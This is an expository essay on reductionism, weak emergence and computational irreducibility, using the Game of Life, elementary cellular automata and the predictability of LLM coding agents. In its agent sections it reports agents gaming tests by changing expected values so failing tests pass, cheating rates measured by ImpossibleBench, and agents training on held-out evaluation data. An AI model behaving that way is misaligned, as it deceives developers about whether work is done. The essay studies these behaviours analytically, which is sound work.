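# Reductionism, weak emergence and computational irreducibility in explaining AI agent behavior

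## What would it mean to know an AI agent completely from its parts?

Reductionism is a family of philosophical views that explain a complex thing through its parts and the relations among them. For example, a physicist can reduce the temperature of a gas to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Two ideas from the study of complex systems, weak emergence and computational irreducibility, describe possible limits to such explanations. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a large-scale property weakly emergent if it follows from what the parts do but can be derived only by simulation. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less computation than the process itself performs.

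An AI agent is a neural network, usually a large language model, that runs in a loop with software tools, a memory and an environment it can change. Its developers can read every number in the network, but whether someone who understood the network completely could also predict the agent's behavior depends a good deal on what "understood completely" and "predict" mean.

### The agent loop

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. In one forward pass the network takes in a sequence of tokens, carries out a long series of multiplications and additions with its weights (the numbers that training has set), and ends with one score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, the probability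 of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The network outputs only these probabilities. Separate code draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again for the next token. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature 0, by convention, the code always takes the top token.

Ordinary program code, called a scaffold or harness, turns a language model into an agent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) defines a coding agent as "a language model inside a harness". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI. The scaffold builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model responds with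 either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to print a file. If it requests a tool call, the scaffold executes the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can run through hundreds of tool calls before a final message ends it. When the text grows too long for the model to take in at once, the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter substitute.

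Suppose a programmer gives such an agent a failing test and asks it to make the test pass. A test is a short program that runs other code and compares the result with an expected value. The agent might print the test file, look up the function that the test calls, find an error there, correct it and run the test again. It might instead change the expected value in the test file, so that the test passes but the error remains. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of reward signals for coding agents, lists this second outcome as "test-oracle tampering".

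The full record of one run is its trajectory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as an opening prompt $C_1$ followed by alternating entries $G_1, R_1, G_2, R_2$ and so on, where $G_k$ is the network's $k$-th response and $R_k$ is what the environment returns. Let $C_k$ stand for all the text up to step $k$, and $E$ for the starting state of the environment. The ordinary rules of probability then give the chance of a whole trajectory $\tau$:

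$$P(\tau \mid C_1, E) = \prod_k P_{\text{net}}(G_k \mid C_k)\; P_{\text{env}}(R_k \mid C_k, G_k, E)$$

The network supplies the factors marked "net", which are products of next-token probabilities. The factors marked "env" come from the machine the agent acts on, and depend on things like what the file contains and whether the command succeeds. For a simple command on an ordinary computer, each "env" factor is close to 0 or 1, but determining which requires knowing the files.

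### Weights, understanding and conditions

Knowing an agent completely can mean having its weights. A model's developer has them, and anyone can download those of an open-weight model. Someone with the weights could calculate, even by hand, the probability of any next token after any text.

It can also mean understanding the weights mechanistically, by having an account of the algorithms they implement that humans can use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability seek such accounts because having the weights has not provided them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that "we understand each individual part; however, we do not understand the system". They compare the interpretability researcher to a physicist who knows every fundamental particle and force perfectly and can move each atom at will. To identify what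 is missing, they use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches it and the physical implementation of that algorithm. For neural networks, people know essentially everything about the implementation but rather little about the algorithm.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call neural networks an exemplar of the pitfalls of reductionism, which seems too strong. The familiar parts of a network are single weights and multiplications, but the research program the two defend explains it through other parts, called features, which are variables the network computes with. Researchers have to discover features because nobody can read them off the list of weights, but an explanation that uses them still runs from parts to whole. The example does count against the assumption that any complete list of parts is already an explanation. For Ayonrinde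 and Jaburi, an explanation compresses the data into something shorter that lets a person reproduce or extend them. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't help anyone understand it. An explanation must also match the network's intermediate steps, not just its outputs. They conjecture that such explanations exist for every network that generalizes, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and concede that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

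A person with the weights and a full mechanistic understanding of them could still lack the external conditions, meaning everything that affects a run but isn't determined by the agent's fixed rules. These include the files at the start, the wording of the request, any outside input during the run, and the random draws. The scaffold's code is part of the fixed rules and is usually the easiest part to understand, since people wrote it and others can read it (OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI). Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar distinction when they write that "only systems behave". A language model outputs a probability distribution, and only a system built around the model can use that output to delete a file.

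The wording of the instructions is an external condition that can change an agent's behavior almost entirely. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) rewrote programming tests to contradict the written specification and told agents to follow the specification, so any pass meant that the agent had taken a forbidden shortcut. On one set of short problems, GPT-5 passed in 92% of cases under a loose prompt and in 1% under a strict prompt that told it to stop and report flawed tests. The same network can therefore cheat on most of these problems or almost none, depending on the prompt, and somebody who studied only the weights would not know which prompt a user had typed.

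Experiments on a neural network are perfectly reproducible, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe them, when the network is treated as a mathematical function, but often not when it runs on real hardware. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents repeatedly at temperature 0, where the rule for choosing tokens involves no chance, and still got different runs. They attribute the differences to the inference software and the environment: floating-point rounding, parallel processing, and the way a server batches requests. The order in which a chip adds numbers is therefore also one of the external conditions.

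### What reductionism claims

Saying that an agent is "just" its parts can be a claim about constitution, explanation or prediction. The first claim is that the agent is nothing over and above its network, scaffold, tools, memory and environment, arranged as they are. The second is that the parts explain what the agent does, and the third is that someone who knows the parts can predict it.

Philosophers express the claim about constitution in terms of supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when no two cases can differ in the first without differing in the second. Whether the agent altered the test supervenes on the details of the run. If two runs have the same weights, code, files, rounding errors and random draws, then the agent altered the test in both or in neither. The reverse does not hold, because many different runs end with an altered test. Hardly anyone disputes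 supervenience for computer programs. Rejecting it would require accepting strong emergence, the doctrine that a whole has properties or causal powers that do not follow from its parts even in principle.

Supervenience guarantees that the details determine the outcome, but not that anyone can predict the outcome from them, or do so with a practical amount of computation. For example, a whole number's prime factors supervene on the number, because two numbers with different prime factors must be different numbers. Yet nobody knows a practical way to find the prime factors of a suitably chosen 600-digit number on existing computers.

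The step from constitution to explanation fails for another reason. Imagine a printout of every multiplication that led up to the token with which the agent overwrote the expected value. The printout leaves nothing out, and a reader who worked through it would still have no idea why this agent changes tests where another one repairs code. A determined reductionist can answer that the printout *is* the explanation, and that only the shortness of human life keeps the reader from seeing it. The disagreement turns on whether an explanation has to be an explanation for somebody. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that it does, because the best explanation depends on the concepts its users already have and on what they want to do with it. If one sides with the reductionist, constitution does entail explanation, but the victory is a cheap one, as an explanation in that sense need not help anybody to anticipate,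 repair or trust the agent. (Whether a usable explanation should mention circuits or the agent's goals is a separate dispute.)

Explanation and prediction are also possible without each other. An engineer who has watched a thousand runs may predict the next one quite well without understanding the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such predictions to those of an oracle, which people believe because of its track record. Conversely, an engineer who reads a finished trajectory may trace the altered test to a misleading error message at the twelfth step, although nobody could have known beforehand that the message would appear.

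The classic picture of knowledge without such gaps comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1814 he imagined an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the position of every thing in it at one instant, and that could analyze all these data. Nothing would be uncertain to this intellect, which later writers named Laplace's demon, and it would know the future as well as the past. The demon has the laws, the complete state of the world at one moment, and unlimited power to calculate. Supervenience gives a human observer none of these. An observer of an AI agent has something close to the laws, in the weights and the scaffold's code, but usually falls short on the other two. The comparison still holds when the agent uses random draws, because a computer normally produces them with a deterministic formula from a starting number, the seed, and a demon that knew the seed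 would know the draws.

### What there is to predict

Exact prediction means stating every step of the trajectory before it happens. Coarse prediction means stating only a property of the trajectory, or how often that property occurs. For the agent with the failing test, the natural targets are the exact trajectory, whether the agent alters the test in this run, and how often it does so over many runs under the same conditions.

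Knowing the exact trajectory would answer the single-run question, but answering that question would not reveal the trajectory. The evidence suggests that the exact trajectory is by far the hardest of the targets. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, built from three models and two scaffolds, on 500 real software problems. Repeated runs of the same agent on the same problem typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For one agent, the median divergence came at the fifth token under its usual temperature and at the fifty-sixth at temperature 0. Small differences could grow. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical, but at the next token one run turned to searching for a particular class and the other to checking the source code in general. The first run then looked inside a single file and later put its change in the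 wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

Yet the share of problems solved stayed fairly steady. When the researchers ran all 500 problems ten times with each agent, the gap between its best and worst success rates was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. That gap makes it harder to rank two similar agents, which was the researchers' concern, but it is small compared with how much the trajectories diverged. Some newer models are steadier still. *EvoWeb* (2026) is a benchmark that tests coding agents on successive requests for changes to a web application. Across three repetitions, the standard deviation of the average grade was 0.004 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Opus 4.8, though three repetitions give only a rough estimate.

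The single-run question sits between the other two, and how hard it is depends on the frequency. Write $g(\tau) = 1$ if the agent alters the test in trajectory $\tau$, and $g(\tau) = 0$ if it does not. The frequency is then

$$q = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid C_1, E)\, g(\tau)$$

If $q$ is near 0 or 1, a forecaster who knows $q$ will almost always predict the next run correctly. If $q$ is one half, the forecaster can do no better than chance on the next run, but the share of runs with altered tests over $n = 10{,}000$ independent runs will still fall close to 50%, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, or half a percentage point. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report a real case where the rate was near 0. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task, and in 10 of the 312 runs the delivered code broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training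 on the file reserved for evaluation. Forecasting "no violation" every time would have been right in 302 runs but would have missed all 10 violations.

A frequency also applies only under stated conditions. In the formula, $C_1$ and $E$ stand for a particular prompt and particular files, and Zhong and colleagues show that a different prompt can move $q$ from one end of the scale to the other. Forecasting how often an agent will alter tests in general use therefore requires knowing what mixture of prompts and files its users will provide.

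### Impossible, costly, or short of information

An argument that knowing a system's parts is not enough to predict its behavior can have one of three conclusions, and Laplace's demon is a convenient way to distinguish them.

Prediction is impossible in the strict sense if a predictor must fail even with the weights, the scaffold, all the external conditions and any finite amount of computation. Logicians have proved this kind of impossibility for certain questions about certain idealized programs, typically questions about what a program will ever do when it has no limit on time or memory.

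Prediction can be possible in principle but take a great deal of computation. Someone who knows all the conditions can always predict a finite run of the coding agent by running an exact copy first, so the question is whether another method would take less computation. Calculating the frequency $q$ by summing over every possible response is infeasible, because a single response of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{500}$ possible values, and the sum includes all of them at every step. Sampling a few hundred runs still gives a useful estimate unless the behavior is very rare.

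The predictor lacks information if they could succeed, perhaps easily, after learning a fact that the network does not contain. For example, if the test file is write-protected, an agent that would otherwise have changed the expected value cannot do so. No amount of studying the weights would reveal that the file is protected, but checking its permissions would.

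## What is weak emergence, and does it leave behavior predictable?

A tornado consists entirely of air, water and dust, yet it keeps its shape and follows a path while the molecules in it come and go. Philosophers call such things emergent. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) says that underlying processes constitute and generate emergent phenomena, yet the phenomena are somehow autonomous from those processes. These two claims seem to conflict, and theories of emergence differ over what this autonomy means. Strong emergence means that the whole has properties or powers that nobody could deduce from the parts, while weak emergence means that they can be deduced, but only by working through the underlying processes step by step.

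### Strong emergence

The British philosopher C. D. Broad gave the classic account of emergence as a failure of deduction. *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (Broad, 1925) argues that explaining the behavior of a whole takes two pieces of knowledge: how the parts behave separately, and the law by which their separate behaviors combine. That law never follows from the separate behaviors alone. For example, two taps that share a pipe may deliver less water when both are open than the sum of what each delivers alone. People have found a general law of combination for mechanical things, so somebody who has never seen a clock can work out from its construction what it will do. Broad thought chemistry might be different. As far as anyone knew in 1925, no general law led from the properties of silver and chlorine to those of silver chloride, so a chemist had to study silver chloride itself. A property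 is emergent in Broad's sense if nobody could deduce it, "even in theory", from the most complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other combinations.

Broad accepted that the parts determine the whole. Silver and chlorine in the right proportions and arrangement always yield something with the properties of silver chloride, so supervenience holds. He denied only that anyone could deduce those properties, and he did so tentatively because he thought it controversial whether anything is emergent in this sense. His chemical example soon became much less convincing, when quantum mechanics provided a general theory of how atoms bond.

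In 1994, as Bedau reports, the philosopher Timothy O'Connor proposed that an emergent property supervenes on the properties of the parts but also has a direct "downward" influence on them, over and above what the parts do to one another. Bedau calls this strong emergence. He grants that it is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic", because the downward power cannot come from adding up the powers of the parts, and nothing else in science behaves that way. He also thinks it plays no useful role in science. Its defenders kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, on embryonic cells and consciousness, which were then about 25 years old.

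Bedau's later paper *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* also discusses a dilemma from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. If events among the parts already have sufficient causes among the parts, a downward cause must either be redundant or break the laws that the parts obey.

The dilemma applies easily to a neural network, whose parts obey the laws of arithmetic. A strongly emergent power would either make some multiplication or addition give a different result from the one the program prescribes, or make no difference to the output. When a chip returns an unexpected number, engineers look for a rounding effect or a hardware fault, and no known behavior of a neural network requires any other kind of explanation. In Broad's terms, a network resembles the clock, because people wrote its law of combination. Bedau counts neural networks among the models that weak emergence is meant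 to fit. He leaves open the possibility that consciousness can't be explained from the parts, but that possibility is no reason to expect a network's arithmetic to give different results.

### The definition

Bedau defines weak emergence for a system $S$ made up of small parts. The system's microstate is the state of all its parts at one time. A macrostate $P$ is a property of the whole system that consists entirely of the states of its parts, and it usually leaves out most of their detail, as the temperature of a gas does. The microdynamic $D$ is the rule that takes the parts from one state to the next. External conditions are whatever affects the parts from outside the system. $P$ is weakly emergent if it can be derived from $D$ and the external conditions, but only by simulation.

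In symbols, let $x_t$ be the microstate at step $t$ and $e_t$ the external conditions that act at that step. Then

$$x_{t+1} = D(x_t, e_t)$$

and $P$ holds at step $t$ if $h(x_t) = 1$, where $h$ is a function that checks a microstate for the property. To simulate is to compute $x_1$, then $x_2$, and so on up to $x_t$, and only then to apply $h$. The work grows in proportion to how far ahead one looks. A short-cut derivation gets from the starting state to $h(x_t)$ without passing through the states in between, as when a physicist uses a formula to find where a falling stone will be after three seconds. Bedau's later paper calls properties with easy derivations "resultant". No single point is a circle, for example, but anyone who knows that all the points of a figure lie at the same distance from a center can conclude at once that the figure is one.

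The definition of weak emergence takes the system's external conditions as given. In a closed system whose rule involves no chance, the only external condition is the starting state. In other systems, the conditions also include anything that enters during the run and the outcome of every chance event. These are the facts a real predictor is most likely to lack, but taking them as given separates unpredictability caused by missing information from unpredictability caused by the difficulty of the derivation. Suppose a program prints "yes" if a coin lands heads and "no" if it lands tails. Nobody can foresee what it will print, but its output is not weakly emergent, because it follows immediately from the toss. A weakly emergent property is laborious to derive even when every outside fact and chance outcome is known.

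Whether a property is weakly emergent does not depend on who derives it. Bedau imagines a "Laplacian supercalculator" that works far faster than any human, and concludes that "she would still need to simulate". Her answers might seem instantaneous to us, but she would reason through every step. Weak emergence also does not depend on whether anyone has found a short-cut. If someone discovers one tomorrow, that will show the property was never weakly emergent.

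### The Game of Life

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on an unlimited grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbors were alive, and a living cell survives if two or three of its neighbors were. All other cells die or stay dead. This rule is the entire microdynamic, and the starting pattern is the only external condition.

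Some patterns have easy short-cuts. In a 2-by-2 block, each living cell has three living neighbors and no dead cell nearby has more than two, so the block never changes. A blinker, which is three cells in a row, switches between horizontal and vertical forever. A glider is a pattern of five cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. We can therefore predict, without running the game, that a lone glider will be a million cells further along after four million steps. Simpler rules have short-cuts for every pattern. In a rule Bedau calls Spreading Life, a cell with any living neighbor comes alive and no cell ever dies, so a single living cell grows into a square of $(2t+1)^2$ cells after $t$ steps.

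The R pentomino is another five-cell pattern, shaped roughly like the letter r. In the first step, its central cell dies because it has four living neighbors, the other four survive, and two new cells come alive, which makes six. The number of living cells then goes 7, 9, 8, 9, 12, 11, 18, according to OEIS's *The number of alive cells in Conway's Game of Life*, and keeps rising and falling irregularly. Every other connected pattern of fewer than six cells settles within 10 steps, as LifeWiki's *R-pentomino* records, but this one takes 1,103 and ends with 116 living cells. Bedau asks whether the R pentomino grows forever, and as far as he knows, the only way to find out is to run it.

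The answer also depends on what "growth" means. Bedau describes the end state as stable and says it fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. But the final pattern listed in Runestone Academy's *Conway's Conjecture* includes six gliders that will keep traveling outward without ever hitting anything. The distance between the outermost living cells therefore keeps growing after the number of living cells has stopped.

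Glider spawning shows how a property can be hard to derive in single cases and still obey a simple law. Bedau suggests counting a pattern as a quick spawner if, within 100 steps, it produces a glider that survives for at least twelve. For a few starting patterns a moment's thought settles the matter: an empty grid never produces a glider, and a grid that contains only a glider already has one. For most patterns he knows no method except running them. One of his two random examples had produced a glider by step 26, while the other had produced none by step 115. Yet anyone can run many random patterns and measure the share $k$ that spawn gliders quickly, which gives the law

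$$\text{prob}(X \text{ is a quick spawner}) = k$$

for a random pattern $X$. Bedau reports that most random patterns do spawn gliders quickly. The value of $k$ must depend on how one draws the patterns, since a field with very few living cells will usually just die out.

Bedau later gave more striking examples by changing the rule slightly. In 3-3 Life, a living cell needs exactly three living neighbors to survive. A random pattern that kept changing for more than 700 steps in the ordinary game collapsed within 14 steps to a few small, stable or blinking remnants, and other starting patterns collapsed similarly. In 2-2 Life, where both birth and survival require exactly two living neighbors, almost every starting pattern grows into a spreading, constantly changing "slime" of living and dead cells. Someone who has watched a handful of runs can predict the general outcome under either rule.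 But the exact remnants or slime still have to be computed step by step, so Bedau counts both behaviors as weakly emergent.

Bedau even counts the general outcome as weakly emergent, because people learned it by watching runs rather than deriving it from the rule. Weak emergence therefore rules out one kind of proof but still allows very reliable predictions by other means. These predictions can have exceptions. He states the collapse of 3-3 Life as a universal law, but a thousand well-separated 2-by-2 blocks would stay unchanged under that rule, because every living cell in a block has three living neighbors. Someone who sampled only random patterns would probably never see this case.

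A regularity also supports better predictions when someone can identify the structure that produces it. A glider gun is a pattern that emits gliders at regular intervals, in one of Bedau's examples every 46 steps. Irregular debris might, by accident, emit six evenly spaced gliders in the same direction. The two records would look alike, but an observer who recognizes the gun can predict a seventh glider, while the debris gives no reason to expect one.

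### Predictable in principle, at a price

Bedau concludes that every weakly emergent property is predictable "at least in principle", because it follows from the microdynamic and the external conditions. Someone with all that information can simulate the system and observe the result. He acknowledges that this departs from Broad and other earlier emergentists, who held that some properties of wholes would be unpredictable even to a person who knew everything about the parts. Under weak emergence, an exact derivation is possible but takes a lot of computation, because the predictor has to go through the same steps as the system.

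Bedau keeps some of the spirit of the older view that emergent behavior is unpredictable. Predicting an open system would require knowing in advance every outside event that will affect it, and predicting a system that involves chance would require knowing every chance event. Nobody has such knowledge except "in principle". This is a real obstacle, but it is a lack of information, and it would be just as serious for the coin-tossing program, which isn't emergent at all.

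Simulating a closed system without chance seems to count as predicting its behavior, though some philosophers would disagree. A computer runs the R pentomino's 1,103 steps in a fraction of a second, so a person working through the same pattern with pencil and paper could use the computer to learn the ending long before reaching it.

Researchers can also predict weakly emergent behavior from theories about the large scale. Bedau describes experiments with a model by the physicist Norman Packard, in which simulated organisms gather food, reproduce and mutate. In earlier runs with fixed mutation rates, populations did best at rates just below a critical band, roughly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Below the band, evolution tended to freeze, and above it the population kept losing what it had learned. The researchers supposed that rates near the band balance the need to keep good strategies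 against the need to try new ones. If so, mutation rates should evolve toward the band when organisms can pass on their own rates, and they did. When the researchers scrambled every organism's foraging genes at step 333,333, making new strategies more important than old ones, the mutation rates rose and later fell back, which also fits the hypothesis. Bedau regards these dynamics as weakly emergent. Nobody had derived them from the rules for individual organisms, but the researchers could predict the evolution toward the band from a hypothesis about the whole population, based on earlier simulations.

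The Game of Life has one stricter limit. Conway proved that suitable arrangements of gliders and other patterns can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle. This result concerns all patterns and unlimited time, so it does not prevent anyone from finding out what a given pattern will look like after a million steps.

The claim of high cost is itself unproved in the standard examples. Bedau says that he knows no proof that the fate of the R pentomino, or the frequency of gliders, can be derived only by simulation. He believes that the claims have plenty of empirical support anyway. The support is weaker than it sounds, because weak emergence requires that no short-cut exists, and the evidence is that people have not found one. For any single pattern there is even a trivial short-cut, namely a program that contains the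 answer and prints it. To exclude such tricks one has to ask for a method that works for many patterns or for any number of steps. (Bedau equates weak emergence with Wolfram's computational irreducibility, which raises the same difficulty.)

### Disputes over the definition

The definition depends on what "simulation" means. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* cites the philosopher Alan Baker, who takes it to mean applying the microdynamic one step at a time. Bedau's own example, the R pentomino, does not quite fit this reading. Applying the rule step by step takes an observer to step 1,103, but no number of further steps could establish that nothing new will ever happen. That conclusion rests on the argument that blocks never change, blinkers repeat, and the departing gliders will not meet anything.

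Bedau allows that a property may be weakly emergent relative to one choice of parts but not another, and that properties differ in how much of the simulation one can skip. For prediction, how much one can skip matters more than whether the property counts as weakly emergent. Someone who could skip nine tenths of the steps would still have to simulate the rest, but would need only a tenth of the computation.

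A second dispute is whether weak emergence is a feature of the world or only of our knowledge of it. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) restates weak emergence in terms of incompressible explanations, which one can reach only by "crawling the causal web", that is, by following the interactions among the parts through time. He considers the objections that we call things emergent only because we don't know a simpler explanation, and that explanations are complex only relative to human minds. He answers that the complexity lies in the network of causes, which would exist without observers.

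The philosopher Jessica Wilson objects that a property can be hard to derive and still be nothing over and above its parts, so the difficulty is a fact about knowledge, not about what exists. Berenstain replies that a limit on every possible knower is more than a human weakness. Georg Cantor proved that nobody can pair off the whole numbers with the real numbers, and people take this as a fact about numbers. She borrows a similar comparison from Baker, that nobody can write an irrational number as a ratio of two whole numbers, but this has nothing to do with anyone's skill at arithmetic. This defends the concept well but supports the examples less, because mathematicians have a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational and Bedau has no comparable proof for the R pentomino.

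Berenstain objects that the definition admits too much. If a grid goes from one random-looking state to another and only simulation reveals the final state, that state counts as weakly emergent even though it contains no pattern worth explaining. She therefore also requires the macrostate to be compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a cell-by-cell list. Her example is a grid of 144 cells, 28 of them black. She says that listing the black cells would take 29 bits instead of 144. That figure is wrong, because it takes about 7 bits to identify one cell among 144, so a plain list would need around 200. But she is right that the grid is compressible, since an efficient code for such grids would take about 100 bits.

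The requirement has a more serious problem. To make compressibility objective, Berenstain measures it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length $K$ of the shortest program that produces the pattern. In a closed system without chance, one such program always consists of the rule, the starting state and the number of steps, so that

$$K(x_t) \le K(D) + K(x_0) + K(t) + c$$

for some constant $c$. A slime in 2-2 Life that has grown from a small seed over many steps is therefore highly compressible, however random it looks, and her requirement does not exclude it. A further condition, which she takes from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, is more helpful. They count a pattern as real only if it supports predictions about cases that nobody has observed yet. By that standard the arrangement of cells inside the slime is not a real pattern, but the fact that slime spreads is.

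### The coding agent in these terms

Bedau's terms carry over to an agent that has to make a failing test pass.

| Term | Game of Life | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| System | The grid of cells | The network, scaffold, tools, memory and the machine they act on |
| Microstate | Which cells are alive | The text so far and the contents of memory and files |
| Microdynamic | The birth-death rule | The forward pass with its fixed weights, the rule for choosing tokens, the scaffold's code and the programs that the tools run |
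| External conditions | The starting pattern | The request and the files at the start, outside input, random draws, and hardware effects such as the order of additions |
| Macrostate | A glider appears within 100 steps | The agent alters the test |
| Simulation | Applying the rule step by step | Running an exact copy under the same conditions |

The weights are entirely part of the microdynamic, so having them doesn't reveal any of the external conditions. The system's boundary is partly a matter of choice. If the agent reads a web page, one can treat the page as outside input or count the web server as part of the system, but including the server only replaces an unknown input with an unknown starting state.

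Ignoring hardware effects, an individual run is deterministic once the random draws are counted among the external conditions. The agent's $k$-th response is a function of the text before it and the draws $u_k$ used to generate it, $G_k = f(C_k, u_k)$. On a machine with no outside connections, the response and the state of the files determine the result $R_k$. The prompt, the files and the draws therefore determine whether the agent alters the test. The frequency $q$ is the probability that randomly chosen draws lead to an altered test, just as $k$ in the glider law is the probability that a randomly chosen pattern leads to a glider.

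Whether an altered test is weakly emergent depends on the run. If the test file is write-protected and the agent cannot lift the protection, the outcome is as easy to derive as the absence of gliders on an empty grid. In an ordinary run, the only known way to derive the outcome from the weights and the external conditions is to run the agent. The altered test is then a plausible case of weak emergence, though, as with the R pentomino, nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. The low rate of cheating that Zhong and colleagues measured under a strict prompt is like the regularity Bedau found for 3-3 Life. It came from watching runs, and it may fail for prompts and files unlike those in the sample.

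Mechanistic understanding could change whether a behavior counts as weakly emergent. Suppose researchers found a feature in the network's first forward pass from which they could deduce whether the agent would alter the test under the given conditions. They would then need only one pass instead of a run of perhaps hundreds of tool calls, so altering the test would not be weakly emergent in those runs. If the feature only predicted the behavior correctly 95% of the time, researchers could not derive the behavior from it, and altering the test could remain weakly emergent, but a forecaster would have most of what they wanted.

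## What is computational irreducibility, and what has been proved about it?

A system is computationally irreducible if there is no substantial shortcut for predicting what it will do. Wolfram developed this idea in the 1980s from systems even simpler than the Game of Life. Computer scientists have since proved several theorems about how hard such systems are to predict, but irreducibility itself has been difficult to define and to prove.

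### Elementary cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together in steps, each according to its own state and the states of its neighbors. The Game of Life is a two-dimensional example. Elementary cellular automata, which Wolfram studied most, have a single row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). A cell's next color depends only on its current color and those of its left and right neighbors. People usually draw each new row below the last, so time runs down the page.

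Three cells can have eight combinations of colors, and a rule must give a new color for each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. Wolfram numbered each rule by listing its eight new colors in a fixed order and reading the list as a binary number.

| Left, middle, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New color, Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
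| New color, Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbors is black. Under Rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right neighbor is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbors are black (Cook 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*).

### Wolfram's claim

Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, presented evidence that all one-dimensional cellular automata fall into four classes. In class 1 the cells settle into a uniform state, and in class 2 they form simple stable or repeating patterns. Class 3 patterns look random, and class 4 patterns mix randomness with regularity. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, gives Rules 250, 108, 90 and 110 as examples of classes 1 to 4 respectively. Wolfram based the classification on observed patterns rather than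 a theorem. He wrote only that class 4 automata are "probably" capable of universal computation, meaning that with a suitable starting row they could carry out any computation a computer can.

A year later, Wolfram (1985) argued in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that there are no shortcuts for predicting such systems. A physicist can predict a system without tracing every step if the physicist's calculation is more sophisticated than any the system can perform. But no computer is more sophisticated than a universal one, so there is no general shortcut for predicting a system that can act as a universal computer. Wolfram suggested that "computational reducibility may well be the exception rather than the rule". He hedged his claims about particular cases, calling four of the seven patterns he illustrated "probably" irreducible and writing that he expected most class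 3 automata to be irreducible too.

The paper also describes how much work a good shortcut can save. The input needed to find the color of a cell in row $t$ includes the starting pattern, the rule and the digits of $t$. In simple cases, finding the answer takes about as much work as reading this input, and even for row 1,000,000 the row number has only seven digits. In an irreducible case, the work grows with $t$ itself, which is exponentially larger than its number of digits.

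Wolfram generalized the argument in *A New Kind of Science* (2002, online at Wolfram Science). He writes that an irreducible system can be predicted only by going through "almost as many steps" as the system itself. He bases this on his principle of computational equivalence, according to which almost any system whose behavior is not obviously simple performs computations of equivalent sophistication. If so, a predictor has no advantage over most of the systems it might try to predict.

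Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence is a conjecture. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that researchers have shown very few cellular automata to be universal, but Wolfram attributes universality to every automaton that does not settle down or oscillate, and to natural processes.

### A complicated pattern with a shortcut

Rule 90 shows that a pattern can look complicated and still be easy to predict. If the starting row has one black cell, the first rows are:

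```
row 0   · · · · ■ · · · ·
row 1   · · · ■ · ■ · · ·
row 2   · · ■ · · · ■ · ·
row 3   · ■ · ■ · ■ · ■ ·
row 4   ■ · · · · · · · ■
```

Write $x_t(i)$ for the color of cell $i$ in row $t$. A cell is black when exactly one neighbor was black, so its color is the sum of the neighbors' colors modulo 2, which means that even sums count as 0 and odd sums as 1:

$$x_{t+1}(i) = x_t(i-1) + x_t(i+1) \pmod 2$$

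Pascal's triangle has the same structure, because each entry is the sum of the two above it. The entries in row $t$ are the binomial coefficients $\binom{t}{k}$, and the black cells in row $t$ are at the positions $2k-t$ from the center where $\binom{t}{k}$ is odd.

Applying the rule twice gives a way to skip rows:

$$x_{t+2}(i) = x_t(i-2) + 2x_t(i) + x_t(i+2) = x_t(i-2) + x_t(i+2) \pmod 2$$

The middle term disappears because it is even. Two steps of Rule 90 therefore amount to one step of the same rule with neighbors two cells away. By the same reasoning, $2^m$ steps amount to one step with neighbors $2^m$ cells away.

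Row 1,000,000 can be reached in seven jumps instead of a million steps, because 1,000,000 is the sum of seven different powers of two: 524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64. Each jump turns every black cell into two, one on either side, and because the powers are all different, no two of the resulting cells coincide. The row therefore contains $2^7 = 128$ black cells. In general, row $t$ has $2^{s(t)}$ black cells, where $s(t)$ is the number of ones in the binary form of $t$. The jumps also give the cells' positions. For example, the black cells nearest the center lie 48,576 cells to either side of it.

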